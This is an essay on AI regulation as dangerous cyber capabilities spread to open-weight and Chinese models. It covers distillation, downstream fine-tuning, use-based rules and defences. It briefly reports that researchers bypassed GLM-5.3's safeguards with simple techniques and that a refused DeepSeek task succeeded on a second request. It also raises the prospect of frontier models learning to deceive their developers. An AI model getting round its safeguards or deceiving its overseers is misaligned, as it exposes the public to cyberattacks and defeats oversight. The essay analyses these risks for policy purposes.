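A release licence would do little to slow development, because it doesn't restrict training or internal use. People who want slower development would need limits on training, research compute or automated research, but these are also the rules most likely to prevent useful experiments.

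## What happens when dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest developers?

The strongest objection to regulating only the largest developers is that one of them may spend billions of dollars building the first model with a dangerous ability, and a much smaller company may give that ability away a few months later. This has already partly happened with hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 because it was good at building cyberattacks. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai was also good at this. A $1 billion spending threshold would probably not cover Z.ai, even if it were American.

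### How fast the cost falls

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate was based on models from 2012 to 2023, and its margin of error ran from five to fourteen months. It was also based on how well models predict text, so the cost of a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

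The cost of using a model can fall faster still. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute compared the cost of using open-weight models with that of older closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Each comparison used hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which cost $0.28 and came out five months later. But Opus 4.6 cost only about 2.5 times as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out four months after it. These figures are based on advertised prices, so they partly reflect each company's intended profit margin.

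### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found when a public closed model first reached that score. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. CAISI ran its own tests of general and cyber ability. Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

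| Measurement | Date | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber skills | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

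It's less clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on its tests open-weight models have been catching up. But Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models, so the gap behind the best existing models is probably larger.

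Models with similar general ability can differ widely in a dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Yet it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

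### Distillation and the American accusations

Chinese developers may have caught up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. Distillation can pass on selected skills cheaply, because a developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it, but it can't reproduce everything the original model can do.

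On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and used resellers that hid the real customers. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that the companies evaded restrictions, broke the terms of use and made distillation the core of their strategy.

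China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, the state-run *Global Times* reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

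Chinese researchers have described their use of American models in published papers, so the dispute is over how much they used them and how much it mattered. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

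The public evidence doesn't settle this. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, but a few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model a lot at the end of its training. Some of the agencies' dates are also puzzling. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on July 16, 2026. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had by then been available to the public for less than three weeks in total, so either Moonshot worked very quickly or Fable contributed only late in the process.

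The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An innocent customer mistaken for a distiller could then get worse answers without knowing why. Offering a model only to selected customers also makes distillation harder, so a release licence could slow the spread of a new ability, though it wouldn't help much once the model was on general sale.

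### What the law can still reach

A capability rule would cover GLM-5.3 no matter how little Z.ai had spent on it, but American officials would struggle to enforce the rule because Z.ai is in China and has already published the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The US government could order American websites to stop hosting the weights and forbid American companies to use them, but a criminal with a copy could keep using it.

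Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem either. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for a competitor of GLM's developer, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again.

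Licensing would have more effect on American developers of open-weight models, but not necessarily on attackers. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. Blocking Ergo would have made little difference to an attacker who could download Kimi, unless Ergo was better at some particular dangerous task. A regulator should therefore consider both how dangerous a model is and what it adds to those already available.

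The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could discourage open-weight releases without banning them, because developers can't monitor or switch off other people's copies. A company might decide not to release its model's weights if it could be held liable for copies that strangers had modified. Congress could end the developer's liability once someone else had removed the safeguards, but victims might then have nobody they could realistically sue.

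A rule aimed at developers can miss a model because its developer is too small or is based abroad. Lowering the threshold to $100 million a year would cover an American company the size of Z.ai, along with many start-ups, but it wouldn't give officials any power in China. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems.

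The 10^26 FLOP threshold in American laws might not cover GLM-5.3 either. The model has 320 billion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, pre-training would reach the threshold only after

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^11) ≈ 52 trillion tokens

which is about three and a half times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If GLM-5.3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, as V3 does, it would need more.

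Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the leading companies would create risks that others don't. A frontier model might learn to deceive its developers during training in ways that weaker models can't, or make a familiar danger worse by doing much more of the work itself. The public would also still need to know what the newest systems could do.

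They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They think a separate set of rules could cover the companies that develop these models if there were few enough, but doubt the number would stay small. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously infringe on personal liberty, and it is doubtful that it would work unless other countries did the same.

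Their reply is partly convincing. Supervising the leading developers doesn't stop a capability from spreading, but it can give everyone else some warning. Before GLM-5.3 arrived, organizations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A gap of four to seven months is useful if people use it to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

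### Companies that modify other people's models

A smaller company can make a dangerous model by fine-tuning an existing one or connecting it to better tools. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies a model in these ways a downstream developer. There are probably thousands of them, from students to multinational companies. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organizations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

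Developers who modify existing models can add abilities or weaken safeguards, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less safe. Fine-tuning to improve a model has typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the dangerous modifications would use far less compute than that.

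Williams and colleagues consider three options, which governments could combine.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | Officials can act against whoever made the model more dangerous | There are a great many of them, and some can't judge the risks they create |
| Make the original developers reduce the risk | They are few, rich and expert | They can't foresee every change, and have little control over published weights |
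| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | Officials have no new group of companies to supervise | Victims may be unable to prove fault, and people can ignore the guidance |

One recommendation is to start with guidance and with requiring the original developers to consider, before releasing a model, how others might modify it. A company that sells access to its model can check who its customers are, limit fine-tuning and watch for misuse. But many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and strict duties could lead cautious developers to forbid useful changes.

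If harm continued, Williams and colleagues would also regulate some downstream developers. The rule would cover a company that modified an already regulated model if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough. This would spare most small companies, but it would miss modified versions of unregulated models. If the law didn't cover Z.ai, for example, an American company could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 without falling under the rule. A better test would be based on what the modified model can do, wherever the original came from.

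### Regulating uses instead

Use-based regulation is the natural fallback because it applies regardless of who made the model. A bank in Ohio that uses GLM-5.3 to decide on loans must obey American law even though the model's developer, Z.ai, is in China. Supporters also like the freedom it gives developers to experiment. It works best for harms caused by legitimate businesses, such as unfair lending, because regulators know where the harm happened and whom to hold responsible. It does much less about people who are already breaking the law, since someone planning a cyberattack will ignore requirements such as filing a risk assessment.

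Another objection is that users often can't detect faults created in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model that has learned to deceive people may deceive its own users, who have little chance of discovering the problem themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from studying rules for banks, online platforms and users of personal data. A developer may not know about a weakness, or may keep it secret for commercial reasons. The danger may also appear only when the user combines products from several suppliers. Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible but give others in the supply chain duties based on what each knows and controls.

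Use-based rules can also become very broad. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and education. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill defined a decision so loosely that it covered small steps on the way to a larger one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed to assess the site's algorithm because it chose who saw the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might also have required an assessment.

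Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but a supermarket chain would have had the same problem. A court might have rejected that reading, but a cautious company would probably have done the paperwork anyway. Texas instead passed a narrower law, HB 149, which mainly forbids developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as intentional discrimination.

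In Hyperdimensional, Ball separates rules about uses from rules about conduct, and favours conduct rules. Under a conduct rule, fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and legislators change the law only where AI makes a new kind of crime possible. They don't have to predict every use of a general-purpose model. But the police have to catch the offender, often after the damage is done and often in another country, so conduct rules are a weak protection against an attack that could kill thousands of people.

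### Making attacks less harmful

Better defences work against a dangerous model no matter who built it or which law covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread. To guard against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens. This screening might miss an unfamiliar design, but it would stop many less skilled attackers.

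The Firefox browser's developers work in public, so people can see the code that fixes a flaw before most users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Sending out updates sooner, or keeping fixes private until the update is ready, would give attackers less time, whichever model they used.

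Defenders also need good models to find flaws before attackers do. Early access for trusted organizations helps, but a small water company is unlikely to be one of them. It will have to rely on its software suppliers to find and fix the flaws, and it will then have to install the updates quickly.
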